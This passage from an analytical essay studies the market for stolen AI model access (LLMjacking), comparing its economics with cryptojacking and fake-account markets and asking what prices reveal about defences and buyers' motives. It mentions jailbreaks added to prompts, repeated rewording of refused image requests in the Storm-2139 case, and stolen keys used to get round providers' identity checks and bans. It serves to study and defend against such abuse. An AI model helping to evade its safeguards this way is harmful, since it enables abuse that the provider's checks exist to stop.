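Every row relies on assumptions. Huang estimated the botnets' electricity use from their average computing power, assuming 30-watt processors and a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The income from the $30 pass depends on the earlier guess about how many subscribers it had. The last row uses the discount that Pillar Security reported, but nobody has shown how much of that storefront's supply was stolen.

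The botnet ratios are low partly because they include only electricity, while a cloud bill also covers the machine, the building and the provider's profit. A Monero coin sells for the same price whether it came from an efficient mining farm or an expensive cloud server, so most of what the victim pays is wasted. People who buy stolen inference compare its price with the official one, so a reseller can collect more of what the victim loses.

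### What a reseller needs and a miner doesn't

A cryptojacker still depends on mining pools and exchanges, and pools can refuse to pay. After Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the wallets used by the Freebuf campaign, one pool banned two of them. Those two wallets had received work from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. The operator moved to another pool, but the ban and a change to Monero's hash function together appear to have reduced the campaign's income considerably. A smaller campaign also changed pools after a ban and kept receiving payments.

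Some pools refused to ban wallets at all. When one pool banned the account of a botnet called HitmanUK in 2013, the botnet's operator flooded the pool's server with traffic, which stopped everyone from mining there for several hours. The pool gave in and restored the account. The botnet had earned only $362 from mining when Huang and his co-authors added up its earnings.

Changing pools costs a miner little, because the new pool pays in the same coin and doesn't care about the miner's reputation. Resellers of inference have more to lose:

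- **The storefront.** Customers need somewhere to find the service. Microsoft's seizure of a website in the Storm-2139 case shows that a court can take it away.
- **Payment.** A payment company can freeze a reseller's money, unless the reseller accepts only cryptocurrency.
- **Reputation.** Buyers can't inspect stolen access before they pay, and other sellers have cheated them. A reseller who starts again under a new name has to win their trust again.
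- **Support.** When a provider blocks keys, customers complain or leave. Jet Night posted notices about its outages, while a miner who loses a server owes nobody an explanation.

Some people who steal inference avoid these burdens. Those who use it themselves need no customers, and those who supply a gateway need only one buyer. The comparison with mining therefore fits these thieves better than it fits the gateways.

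Customer demand also limits how much stolen inference is worth. A miner earns coins from each extra computer right away, but a gateway earns nothing from an extra key until customers use it. Permiso's leaked key got little use for 40 days before someone made thousands of calls with it. Miners share a nearly fixed supply of coins, so each earns less as others add computing power, whereas the market for inference can grow.

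### Slow losses and sudden bills

Google, as quoted by Muncaster, contrasts the "gradual resource consumption" of cryptojacking with the sudden charges of LLMjacking. In the first section's formula, mining usually has a low rate of use, *r*, and a long lifetime, *T*. Of the 15 Monero campaigns that earned more than 10,000 coins, eight had been active for about four years. Some mining malware runs only when the computer is idle, so that its owner won't notice.

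Stolen inference can run up a victim's costs much faster than cryptojacking, because a stolen key gives immediate access to servers the provider is already running. In 2024, Sysdig reported a case in which LLMjacking cost a victim $30,000 in three hours.

Miners who control a cloud account can also move fast. The same Sysdig report describes an attack that launched more than 500 mining servers in 20 seconds. If each server cost $1 an hour, the bill would grow by $500 an hour, or $12,000 a day. Matching the $10,000 an hour of the LLMjacking case would take 10,000 such servers, probably far more than the account's quota would allow.

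ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats* explains that mining is easier to notice than stolen model use because only mining shows up as heavy processor use.

### Google's forecast

Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking over cryptojacking because it is so lucrative. A rough calculation supports this for someone who has broken into a cloud account. If the account allows $10,000 of charges before the provider blocks it, mining would earn about $190 at Sysdig's ratio. Reselling model access would earn $500 at 5% of list price, or $5,000 at half of list price.

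Reselling at anything over 2% of list price earns more than mining, but only if customers use the whole $10,000 in time. At 5%, they would have to use at least 38% of it, and more to cover the cost of running the service. If the price of Monero rose fourfold, mining would bring in about $755, more than reselling at 5%, at least until other miners joined and made mining harder.

The forecast also depends on how much of this money reaches the people who break in. If gateways pay very little for keys, a thief may prefer to mine cryptocurrency. Techzine also reports that average prices for AI accounts doubled in 2026, which at least gives thieves more reason to look for them.

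Google's published evidence for the switch itself is weaker. Its large figures show what victims were charged rather than what criminals earned, and Muncaster's report contains no count of mining cases for comparison. Companies are also more likely to call Mandiant about a sudden bill of $100,000 than about a miner that has slowly used spare capacity for a year.

An intruder could mine cryptocurrency and sell inference from the same hijacked cloud account at the same time, because the account may have separate quotas for servers and models. An intruder can also run AI models on the hijacked servers, as Google suspects UNC6508 of doing. Running models this way doesn't produce cryptocurrency or require customers.

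The forecast is least convincing for ordinary infected PCs. Most have no valuable AI key and can't run a model that customers would pay much for, but they can still mine cryptocurrency. Huang points out that mining adds income at very little extra cost for someone who already uses infected PCs to send spam or steal passwords. LLMjacking could therefore become the first choice in hijacked cloud accounts while mining remains common on home computers.

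## Botnet installs and fake accounts: what prices revealed about defences

Mining pools publish what they pay, so researchers could add up cryptojackers' income. Sellers of infected computers and fake accounts keep no public records, but they advertise prices, which several groups of researchers have used to measure companies' defences. A new check that makes fake accounts harder to create should raise their price, and the price should fall if criminals find a way around the check. Basic economics helps explain why this reasoning has worked in some cases and failed in others.

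### The price of an infected computer

Criminals who want to run malware on thousands of computers can hire a pay-per-install service instead of breaking into the computers themselves. The service charges for each computer on which it runs the customer's program. Many of these services buy access from affiliates. An affiliate infects a victim's computer with a small program called a downloader, which fetches whatever the service's customers have paid to install, and the service pays the affiliate a commission.

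For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four pay-per-install services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated the services' downloaders to collect the malware without infecting anyone or earning an affiliate a commission. They connected from 15 countries to see what each service sent where. Their 1,060,895 downloads yielded 9,153 different programs. Of the 20 most common malware families at the time, 12 spread through pay-per-install.

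A thousand installs cost $100 to $180 in the United States and Britain, $20 to $160 in other European countries, and less than $10 in most of the rest of the world. An install on one American computer could therefore cost 18 cents, and an install on one in Asia less than a cent.

American computers were worth more to some buyers, so the price gap doesn't show that they were better protected. People selling fake antivirus software needed victims who understood the language and could pay. The operators of Rustock, a program for sending spam, needed little more than an internet address and showed no preference for any country.

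Buyers paying these prices also didn't get sole use of a computer, because services installed several customers' programs on the same machine. In one test, a single downloader led to at least ten other programs being installed in under ten minutes.

The prices are more useful for measuring the cost of recovering from a takedown. If the authorities cleaned all 10,000 American computers in a botnet, its operator could buy 10,000 more for at most $1,800. At the cheapest Asian rate, replacements would cost about $80. Caballero and colleagues therefore saw the services that sold installs as better targets than individual botnets, since many botnets relied on a few services. But they expected new services to replace any that closed, and recommended finding and arresting the people who ran them.

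Comparing prices from different periods can mislead too. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install* reported in 2016 that developers in the commercial branch of the trade paid 10 cents to $1.50 per install. These developers were buying a different product, because their programs, such as ad injectors, came bundled with other software. Their prices therefore don't show whether computers had become harder to infect.

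### Buying fake Twitter accounts

A defence is easier to judge when the same product is on sale with and without it. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) made such comparisons for Twitter accounts, which spammers bought in bulk. With Twitter's permission, they placed 144 orders with 27 merchants over ten months and received 121,027 accounts at a median price of 4 cents. They spent more than $5,000, according to Krebs on Security (2013).

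Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 for those without. Merchants sold email accounts for about $5 or $6 per thousand, so the $17 difference probably also covered the work of answering the confirmation message. But the accounts from merchants who confirmed addresses may also have been better in other ways, in which case the check itself added less than $17 to the price.

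Phone verification seemed to add much more to the price. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts for about 10 cents without it and 45 cents to $1.50 with it. The researchers didn't have permission to buy Facebook accounts, so they couldn't check whether the advertised accounts were genuine.

Twitter also used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, when someone registered several accounts from one internet address. Merchants failed 92% of the CAPTCHAs they faced, but they still filled most orders within a day because a program can keep trying at little cost. The price of an account reflects the cost of those retries, which the failure rate leaves out.

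Prices barely moved during the study. Thomas and colleagues took this as a sign that Twitter was putting little pressure on the merchants, and other evidence supports that interpretation. Twitter eventually caught only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused. Merchants could safely stockpile accounts, and the median account was 31 days old when they sold it.

The researchers then identified several million fake accounts from patterns in how each merchant's software chose names and filled in the sign-up form. With their help, Twitter disabled an estimated 95% of all the accounts that the 27 merchants had registered.

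Immediately afterwards, the researchers ordered accounts from the ten merchants with the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 they received, 90% no longer worked. One merchant said that all the stock was gone, "Not just mine". Another posted a notice that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, 54% of a new batch of 6,879 accounts did not work when they arrived.

Yet the researchers saw no appreciable rise in price, even though merchants were delivering more dead accounts. At 4 cents per account, buyers effectively paid 40 cents for each working one just after the purge and a little under 9 cents two weeks later, or less if the merchant replaced dead accounts. Someone who watched only the advertised prices would have missed both the severe shortage of working accounts and the partial recovery that followed.

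### Phone-verified Google accounts

In a second study, advertised prices did follow the state of the defences. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked 14 merchants who sold Google accounts that had passed phone verification, which required someone to enter a code sent to a phone number. The researchers bought 2,217 accounts from seven of them, at $85 to $500 per thousand. All the accounts worked on delivery, but Google had disabled 68% within a month.

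During the study, account prices fell by 30-40% at the cheaper end of the market. Phone numbers are supposed to be expensive to obtain in bulk, so the fall suggested that merchants had found a cheap supply. That supply included internet phone services, some of which gave out numbers for free. About a quarter of a sample of 300,000 accounts that Google had disabled for abuse used these services. For a time, merchants could turn one solved CAPTCHA into 25 verified accounts.

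In January 2014, Google blocked the numbers that merchants were getting this way. It also set a limit of one account per number for other internet phone numbers and those of some Indian and Indonesian carriers. Prices returned to their earlier level, a rise of 43-67% after the 30-40% fall.

When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, 12% used numbers from the most heavily abused internet carrier, down from 80%. Merchants had changed suppliers, as Google intended, although some had found internet phone services that the researchers hadn't seen before.

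In its abstract, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) says only that the cheap numbers "correlated" in time with the price drop. The evidence that they caused it is still good, because the price moved in the expected direction twice and the purchased accounts showed the supply of numbers changing. From the price alone, the researchers couldn't have ruled out a fall in demand followed by a recovery.

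Google's limits made each new account more expensive to create, while Twitter's purge destroyed accounts that merchants had already paid to create but did not change the cost of making new ones. A purge raises the long-run price only if merchants expect more purges and charge enough to cover the losses.

### How much of a cost increase buyers pay

Even a control that makes every account more expensive to create may not raise the price by the same amount. A control that adds 2 cents to a merchant's cost per account works like a 2-cent tax, except that no government collects the money. McGraw Hill's *Elasticity and tax incidence* defines the buyers' share of a tax as the rise in the price they pay divided by the tax.

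In a competitive market, the share of a small cost increase that reaches the price is:

dp/dc = e_s / (e_s + e_d)

Here *p* is the price and *c* is the cost that the control adds to each account. The supply elasticity, e_s, is the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price they receive rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, e_d, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. Both are positive. In words, buyers pay most of the added cost when sellers can easily leave the trade and buyers can't easily do without the product.

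Suppose fake accounts cost 10 cents, a control adds 2 cents to the cost of each, and e_s is 3. The effect depends on the buyers:

| Buyers | e_d | Share of the 2 cents passed on | New price | Change in accounts sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will pay almost anything | 0.1 | 97% | 11.9 cents | down 2% |
| Somewhat sensitive to price | 1 | 75% | 11.5 cents | down 15% |
| Very sensitive to price | 3 | 50% | 11 cents | down 30% |

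In the middle row, the formula gives 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, so the price rises by 1.5 cents. That is 15%, and with e_d at 1, buyers purchase 15% fewer accounts. Sellers keep 9.5 cents after the added cost, 5% less than before, and with e_s at 3 they also offer 15% less, so the two sides match. (These are approximations, which get worse as the changes get larger.)

The control has the same effect on sellers' costs in every row, but the price rises most where the control prevents the least abuse. A large price rise is good evidence that a control has raised sellers' costs, but a company also needs to know how many accounts criminals bought to work out how much abuse the control prevented. If buyers are very sensitive to price because another platform's accounts would work just as well, some of the abuse has only moved to that platform.

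The formula assumes many competing sellers. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) extends the analysis to markets with less competition, where the share passed on also depends on sellers' power over prices and on how demand changes as prices rise. In a market with a few large vendors, the share may therefore be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

### When more demand looks like a better defence

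A price can also rise because more people want the product. In the middle row of the table, the control raised the price to 11.5 cents and cut sales by 15%. If there had been no control and buyers had wanted 60% more accounts at every price, the price would also have risen to about 11.5 cents, but sales would have gone up by 45%, and a company that watched only the price would have mistaken the increase in abuse for a successful defence.

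The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of text-message verification, in which a vendor receives a platform's code on one of its own phone numbers and passes it to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper that introduced it, says the index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including OpenAI.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports how the price of verifying fake accounts on eight platforms changed in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They think the increases came from political campaigns buying more accounts. Telegram and WhatsApp show users' phone numbers, so an account meant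 to look local needs a local number, whereas a Facebook account from one country can be used to post about an election in another.

That explanation fits the pattern well, because if phone rules had tightened for all platforms before elections, Facebook's prices should have risen too. There is also no sign that Telegram and WhatsApp strengthened their own checks before elections in dozens of countries, which could also explain the pattern.

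Prices also differ widely between countries. Over the year to July 2025, an average verification cost:

| Country | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification to buy one. This explanation is more convincing than reading pay-per-install prices as a measure of security, because it rests on a specific cost that vendors have to pay. Japan and Australia differ from Britain in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much a British identification rule would add to prices.

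Comparisons between platforms are harder to interpret. The average worldwide price of a verification was 8 cents for Meta, 12 cents for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. But a vendor can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, says that vendors recover the cost of the card from the apps in high demand and then profit from selling verifications for the others. A platform's verifications can therefore be cheap because few people want them, even if its checks are as strict as those of other platforms.

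The index's average price can also change when no vendor changes its price. According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, each price counts in proportion to the number of verifications on offer. Suppose one vendor has 9,000 verifications at 10 cents and another has 1,000 at 50 cents, for an average of 14 cents. If the first vendor sells all but 1,000 of its stock, the average rises to 30 cents. The index also publishes stock levels, which would show the drop, but stock could be low either because a control is working or because buyers have bought more than usual.

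A control can even remove the price. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers. This apparent success left no Russian price to measure, and vendors in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

Britain may provide a better test because in April 2025 it became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that supply these numbers. The Cambridge researchers suggest using the index to measure the law's effect. Russian and Chinese companies were still offering temporary British numbers in September 2026, according to *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026), an investigation by *The i Paper* republished by ChinaTechNews. That doesn't show whether the law has worked, since the numbers could be scarcer or more expensive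 than they would have been without it. A useful test would compare British prices with those in similar countries before and after enforcement began.

### Whether advertised prices mean anything

All these methods assume that people actually trade at advertised prices. Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), argued that this assumption is false in some criminal markets. They examined chat channels where people offered stolen identities, card details and hacking tools. Other researchers had added up such offers and concluded that large sums were changing hands.

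Herley and Florêncio asked why anyone would sell stolen credentials for a small fraction of their apparent value. If a thief had even a one-in-ten chance of taking $1,000 from a bank account, the login would be worth $100 to that thief, who would have no reason to sell it for $5. So the login probably doesn't work or is very hard to turn into money, or the seller plans to take the $5 and deliver nothing.

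The channels were full of such cheats, known as rippers. Buyers couldn't tell them from honest sellers, so the channels were a market for lemons, like the relay market Zhang and colleagues described. The risk of being cheated lowers what a buyer should offer any seller. If half of all sellers are rippers, a buyer who would pay $10 for a working login should offer no more than $5. Herley and Florêncio concluded that criminals who could form trusted groups would trade among themselves, leaving the open channels to newcomers and the people who cheat them.

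This objection weakens prices as a measure of defences in two ways. Advertised prices may come from sellers with nothing to sell. Prices can also move when the share of rippers changes, even if the defences stay the same. If rippers fell from half of all sellers to a fifth, the same buyer would offer up to $8, a rise of 60%.

The best way to check whether merchants' advertised prices are real is to buy the goods and test them. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues placed a trial order with each merchant selling Twitter accounts before deciding whether to continue, and received 140 of their 144 orders. Every account in the first purchase of Google accounts worked. These merchants were selling real products at the prices they advertised.

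The researchers also uncovered a good deal of cheating by merchants. Eight Twitter merchants tried to sell them a total of 3,317 duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell them the same 1,000 accounts three times. Because the researchers left the passwords unchanged, they could see that someone else later logged in to 10% of their accounts. Merchants had resold 6% of the accounts to other customers. The researchers chose which merchants to keep using partly by quality, so the market as a whole may have been worse.

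The Cambridge team got even more uneven results when it tried to verify American Facebook accounts. One large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Dek says much of the difference arises because platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers, while the better vendors use physical SIM cards. If both vendors charged 10 cents per attempt and gave no refunds for failures, a successful verification would cost on average 48 cents from the first and at most 11 cents from the second.

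Testing suits this trade because the goods are cheap and a buyer can check them within minutes. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, has tested social media platforms in a similar way every year since 2019. It buys likes and comments for posts it created, then measures how much of the fake activity the platforms detect and remove.

Some markets also have ways to limit cheating. *Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour*, a study of darknet markets, links less fraud to seller reputation and to escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer receives the goods. It links wordy product descriptions, which any seller can write, to more fraud. A price from a market with escrow therefore deserves more trust than one from an open chat channel.

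By this standard, the pay-per-install prices are the weakest of the four sets. Caballero and colleagues took them from three sellers' websites and didn't buy any installs. Their million downloads show that the services were busy, but not what customers paid. They did find affiliates of one service who were also customers of another, apparently buying installs cheaply and reselling them at a higher price. If so, the affiliates must have found the price differences real enough to trade on.

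Buying the goods doesn't show what sellers earn, so Thomas, McCoy and colleagues estimated revenue by counting the fake accounts that had sent tweets or formed connections, treating those as sold, and multiplying them by the merchants' prices. The total was $127,000 to $459,000 over a year. That averages $4,700 to $17,000 for each of the 27 merchants, before costs, although most also sold accounts for other websites. The merchants delivered real goods, as Herley and Florêncio's critics would expect, but their revenue from them was about as low as Herley and Florêncio would have predicted.

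## What buyers and prices show about the motives for misuse

Researchers could learn something from the price of a fake Twitter account because such accounts are largely interchangeable. Stolen inference varies far more, so its price is harder to interpret. Sellers may offer a single API key, a monthly plan, a jailbroken chatbot or a share of someone's promotional credit. Buyers may want a lower bill, a service unavailable in their country, images the provider prohibits or an account in someone else's name.

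The table below compares the main cases, including a new one from Unit 42, a research and incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 has worked on thefts in which attackers added exposed credentials to a relay's pool within minutes, and charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained them. In some cases, the team connected the malicious calls to domains running New API, the open-source software behind many relays. This is more direct evidence than a low price that stolen keys supply relays. Okta also mentions a loss of nearly $1 million, as Google does for Jet Night. Some of these may be the same theft, so adding the figures could count the same loss twice.

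| Case | Source of supply | Product | Price | Discount on list price | Loss to the account holder | Known use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permiso's bait key | Key left on GitHub | Role-play chat | Unknown | Unknown | $3,500 | Almost all sexual role-play | Strong on use, but mostly one service |
| The $30 pass | Stolen keys | 30 days of many models | $30 | Roughly 91-95%, from a guess at subscriber numbers | At least $4,777 a day | Probably role-play | Strong on traffic, weak on income |
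| Storm-2139 | Stolen Azure keys | Image generation with filter evasion | Unclear | Unknown | Over $5,000 | Sexual images of celebrities, other banned images | Detailed, but from the plaintiff |
| Chatbots on GPT-3.5 | Unknown | Chatbots branded for crime | $65-$120 a month | None; far above list price | None known | Unknown | Strong on the product, weak on buyers |
| Pillar's storefront | Unclear | Models from over 30 providers | Varies by model | 40-60% | None reported | Unknown | Weak on supply |
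| Jet Night | Stolen access, at least in part | "Unlimited" plan | About $60 a month | 40-76% off comparable plans | Almost $1 million | Unknown, partly automated | Strong on loss, weak on use |
| Unit 42's relay cases | Exposed credentials | Many models | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly $1 million | Unknown | Strong on theft, weak on use |
| Poison Claude | Amazon sign-up credits | Claude tokens and plans | 5-15% of list price | 85-95% | None; Amazon bears the cost | Unknown | Strong on price; the seller's word on supply |
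| Chinese relays | Shared plans, credits, some theft | Tokens for Claude and other models | About 14 cents per $1 of use | About 86%, more at the cheapest | Depends on the source | Coding, study, some distillation | Good on price, weak on who buys |
| MONST3R-AI | Keys that the buyer supplies | Scanner for security holes | Unknown | Not applicable | Unknown | No confirmed victims | The seller's claims |

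In most of these cases, researchers saw either the use or the price, but not both. Permiso and Microsoft learned what customers made but not what they paid. For Jet Night and Poison Claude, the prices are known but not what customers made. The $30 pass comes closest to showing both use and price, but its use for role-play is inferred from the communities around such proxies. So the table can't show whether people with worse intentions pay more.

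Traffic data don't show what stolen access is used for. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which a financially motivated attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Software must have sent them, since they averaged more than 1,600 a second, but the software could have been serving customers, testing the account's limits or attacking someone.

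### Where the "up to 97%" discount comes from

ClawBeat's *LLMjacking can run up your business' AI bill fast* (2026) summarizes a ZDNet article from 29 September, which reported that criminals could get access to AI models at up to 97% off. The table does not include this discount. The summary names John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as a source.

Hultquist had already spoken to the Financial Times, which ran its report on 26 September, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) ("Hackers sell AI model access on the dark web for as little as 3% of the official price"). 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* ("Hackers set their sights on AI's 'gold mine'") retells the interview and attributes the figure to Google's researchers, who found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models for sale on dark-web markets. The ZDNet and Financial Times figures therefore almost certainly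 come from the same Google finding.

The figure is also a maximum. 龙 gives no average or number of listings and doesn't mention anyone buying the access to check that it worked, so a single advertisement from a seller with nothing to deliver could have produced the figure.

The size of a discount also depends on the price it is measured against. Google compares the offers with the top ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which cost up to $200 a month. At 97% off, a $200 plan would cost $6. If it allowed $2,000 of use at API prices, as in the earlier example of a shared subscription, a buyer who used all of it would pay 0.3% of list price for the tokens. Okta also measures against subscriptions, and found discounts of 70-90%. Lenhard's medians of 94.1% to 97.8% are close to Google's figure, but they are discounts on tokens sold through relays, so they don't confirm it.

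Whichever figure is right, a deep discount mainly shows that sellers get access cheaply, and sometimes for free. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines data that malware had copied from 5,871 computers, which someone released on Telegram in August 2026. Vendors give away such collections to attract paying subscribers. This one included 24 working API keys for AI services and 164 unexpired login tokens for Anthropic accounts. Sellers who start from free material and compete with others doing the same can't charge much, even if their customers badly want the product.

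### Four reasons to buy

Someone who only wants to save money will never pay more than list price, and will pay less if the access might stop working. Prices for stolen access should therefore rise and fall with the provider's official prices. The $30 pass, Poison Claude, Jet Night and the forum members looking for cheap premium accounts all fit this motive. Unit 42 also says that many relay customers are developers who want cheap access.

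Demand of some kind has clearly grown. Kasada, which sells protection against bots, counted an average of 3,845 paid AI accounts sold per day on the criminal marketplaces it monitors in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a day a quarter earlier, while supply stayed roughly flat. If "supply" means accounts on offer, almost all of them had previously gone unsold, which is odd enough that Kasada may have changed what it counts. But Techzine reports that Google found average account prices doubled in 2026, and when prices and sales rise together, the usual reason is that more people want the product.

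Kasada takes the jump as a sign that criminals now depend on premium AI. It counted about 346,000 accounts in a quarter, which seems far more than hacking groups would need for their own use. Relays that buy in bulk for ordinary customers could explain much of it.

People whom a provider won't serve can't buy at the official price, so some should be willing to match or exceed it elsewhere, and prices should be higher where the official service is closed. The Russian student in Sysdig's logs, the customers of Chinese relays and the Chinese companies accused of distillation all fit this explanation, but the prices fit it only partly. Relays in China charge about a seventh of list price, because dozens of sellers with cheap supply compete there. But ten of the 20 relays that Wu and colleagues tested charged about the official price or more, so their customers weren't buying to save money. Those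 customers may live in excluded countries, or may just like having many models available through one account.

Identity checks could make this motive easier to measure. Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie. Account suppliers responded by recruiting people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, which draws on Qian's research. A verified account should now cost more than an unverified one. The price difference would indicate the cost of getting past the check, but not whether the buyer is a student in Shanghai or a fraudster.

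A third group wants output that the provider refuses to give. If many buyers belong to it, access that includes a working jailbreak should sell for more than plain access to the same model, and the price gap should be widest for models with the strictest safeguards. The evidence for this motive comes from how people used the models. Storm-2139's users kept rewording rejected requests, and the operator who used Permiso's key added jailbreaks to the role-play prompts.

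Criminals may need forbidden output less often than expected. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire says in *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* that many hacker crews use mainstream models "the way everyone else does", for research, translation, emails and debugging. A model has little reason to refuse to translate an email. Feick also points out that some buyers want the data in an AI account. Saved conversations might contain company secrets worth more than access to the model, so the price of a stolen account doesn't reflect only the value of that access.

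Buyers who want to hide would probably pay extra for a seller who takes cryptocurrency, asks for no name and keeps no logs. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* explains that an attacker would avoid using their own account because providers close accounts linked to malicious activity and investigators can trace payments. The China-linked groups that Google saw using disposable and pooled accounts fit this motive. MONST3R-AI's buyers would also fit it if they use the product as advertised.

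But cheap sellers offer a good deal of anonymity at no extra charge. Poison Claude accepts only cryptocurrency despite its low prices, and Okta says many such services require no personal information to open an account. Sellers save work by not checking customers. The buyers who most need to hide therefore pay the same as everyone else, so the price doesn't show their motive.

### The missing comparison

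To measure what buyers will pay to escape safeguards, a researcher would need to compare the prices of two offers from the same seller, for the same model and with the same allowance, that differ only in whether they include a jailbreak. A similar pair that differed only in whether buyers had to register would show what they will pay for anonymity.

None of the prices in the table allows either comparison. The closest are those of the three chatbots from 2023 that ran on GPT-3.5, which cost far more than the model's list price. That markup does not reliably show a premium for criminal use, because the most expensive chatbot seems to have had no jailbreak and the cheapest performed best. Customers were paying for what the sellers claimed, and no one recorded what plain stolen access to GPT-3.5 cost at the time.

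Even in an ideal comparison, the lack of a premium for jailbroken access would show very little, though a premium would show that some people pay to escape safeguards. Suppose plain access costs $10 a month and the jailbroken version $15. Everyone who chooses the jailbroken version values the jailbreak at $5 or more, but one buyer may value it at $6 and another at $500. If someone then posts a free jailbreak that works just as well, the premium disappears, although both buyers want forbidden output as much as before.

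Sellers' guarantees might be more informative. 龙 reports that some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks an account. Suppose a $10 account lasts a student a month, but lasts only a week for someone who uses it to write phishing emails. The phisher would otherwise need about four accounts a month, so the guarantee saves them about $30, while the student saves nothing. If guaranteed accounts sell for much more than ordinary ones, buyers expect to lose accounts often. That still wouldn't show that misuse is the reason, because providers also block accounts for sharing and payment fraud.

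### Open-weight models as a limit on price

Anyone who can use an open-weight model instead has a limit on what they will pay for stolen access:

*P* ≤ *O* + *Q*

*P* is the price of the stolen access, *O* is the cost of doing the same work with an open-weight model, and *Q* is the extra amount the closed model's better results are worth to that buyer. *Q* can be negative, because someone worried about refusals or surveillance may prefer a model on their own machine even if its answers are worse.

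In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September was three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. In another of the report's comparisons, an open model was two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. So work that costs $200 on a leading closed model might cost $60 to $120 on an open one.

The 40-60% discount at Pillar's storefront would bring the cost of the same work to $80-$120, which saves nothing for a buyer willing to accept slightly worse answers from an open model. At 90% off, the work would cost $20, well below the open-weight price. Cheap supply and competition keep prices down at that end of the market, and open models do not yet limit them. If the price of stolen access there tripled to $60, many customers would have a reason to switch to open models.

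How much *Q* is worth depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. It takes an open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a public closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

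Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best of them, so the comparison may predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lag of six or seven months is still short, and GLM-5.3 is already dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A stolen key could give an attacker a stronger model or a lower bill, but an attacker who can spend $1,000 per attack can do serious damage without one.

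Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one distillation case, the operations involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Fable or Mythos classes. According to Raschka's dates, no public closed model reached 337 points before 1 September. By that measure, anyone who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro today has a more capable model than those groups were using.

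The index measures general ability, though, and Raschka doesn't compare prices or refusals. A model of this class also needs much more hardware than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent that hardware from a hosting company, which can ask for their names and refuse to serve them.

### Billing fraud or a gap in misuse prevention

On one view, the trade is mainly billing fraud. Most people buy stolen inference for the same reason people watch pirated films. The logs researchers have examined contain mostly role-play, along with homework, coding and tests, and relay customers seem to be largely students and developers. People who want to cause harm can open disposable accounts or download a model, so closing the trade in stolen keys would barely slow them. The victim is whoever is billed for the stolen usage, so the obvious remedy is to limit how much they can be charged.

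The other view is based on how providers prevent misuse. A network's owner can legitimately ask a model to look for weaknesses in it, and an intruder may send an identical request to commit a crime. Providers therefore rely partly on knowing who the customer is and on banning customers who break the rules. Stolen access defeats both safeguards, as it did in the Storm-2139 case, and Okta warns that attacks run on stolen AI accounts are far harder for investigators to trace.

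On this view, the typical customer is irrelevant because a few people can do most of the harm. Most of the conversations in Permiso's log were role-play, but a small share involved the sexual exploitation of children. Anthropic says its report covers the most notable cases of misuse it has found, not typical ones. Some involve suspected state-sponsored hackers or surveillance systems built to identify dissidents, and an average over all users would not reveal them.

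The evidence for mundane use is also weaker than it looks. The logs miss thieves who avoid accounts with prompt logging. And if Feick is right about how hacker crews work, a researcher who sorted prompts by content would count a crew's translations and debugging as ordinary use.

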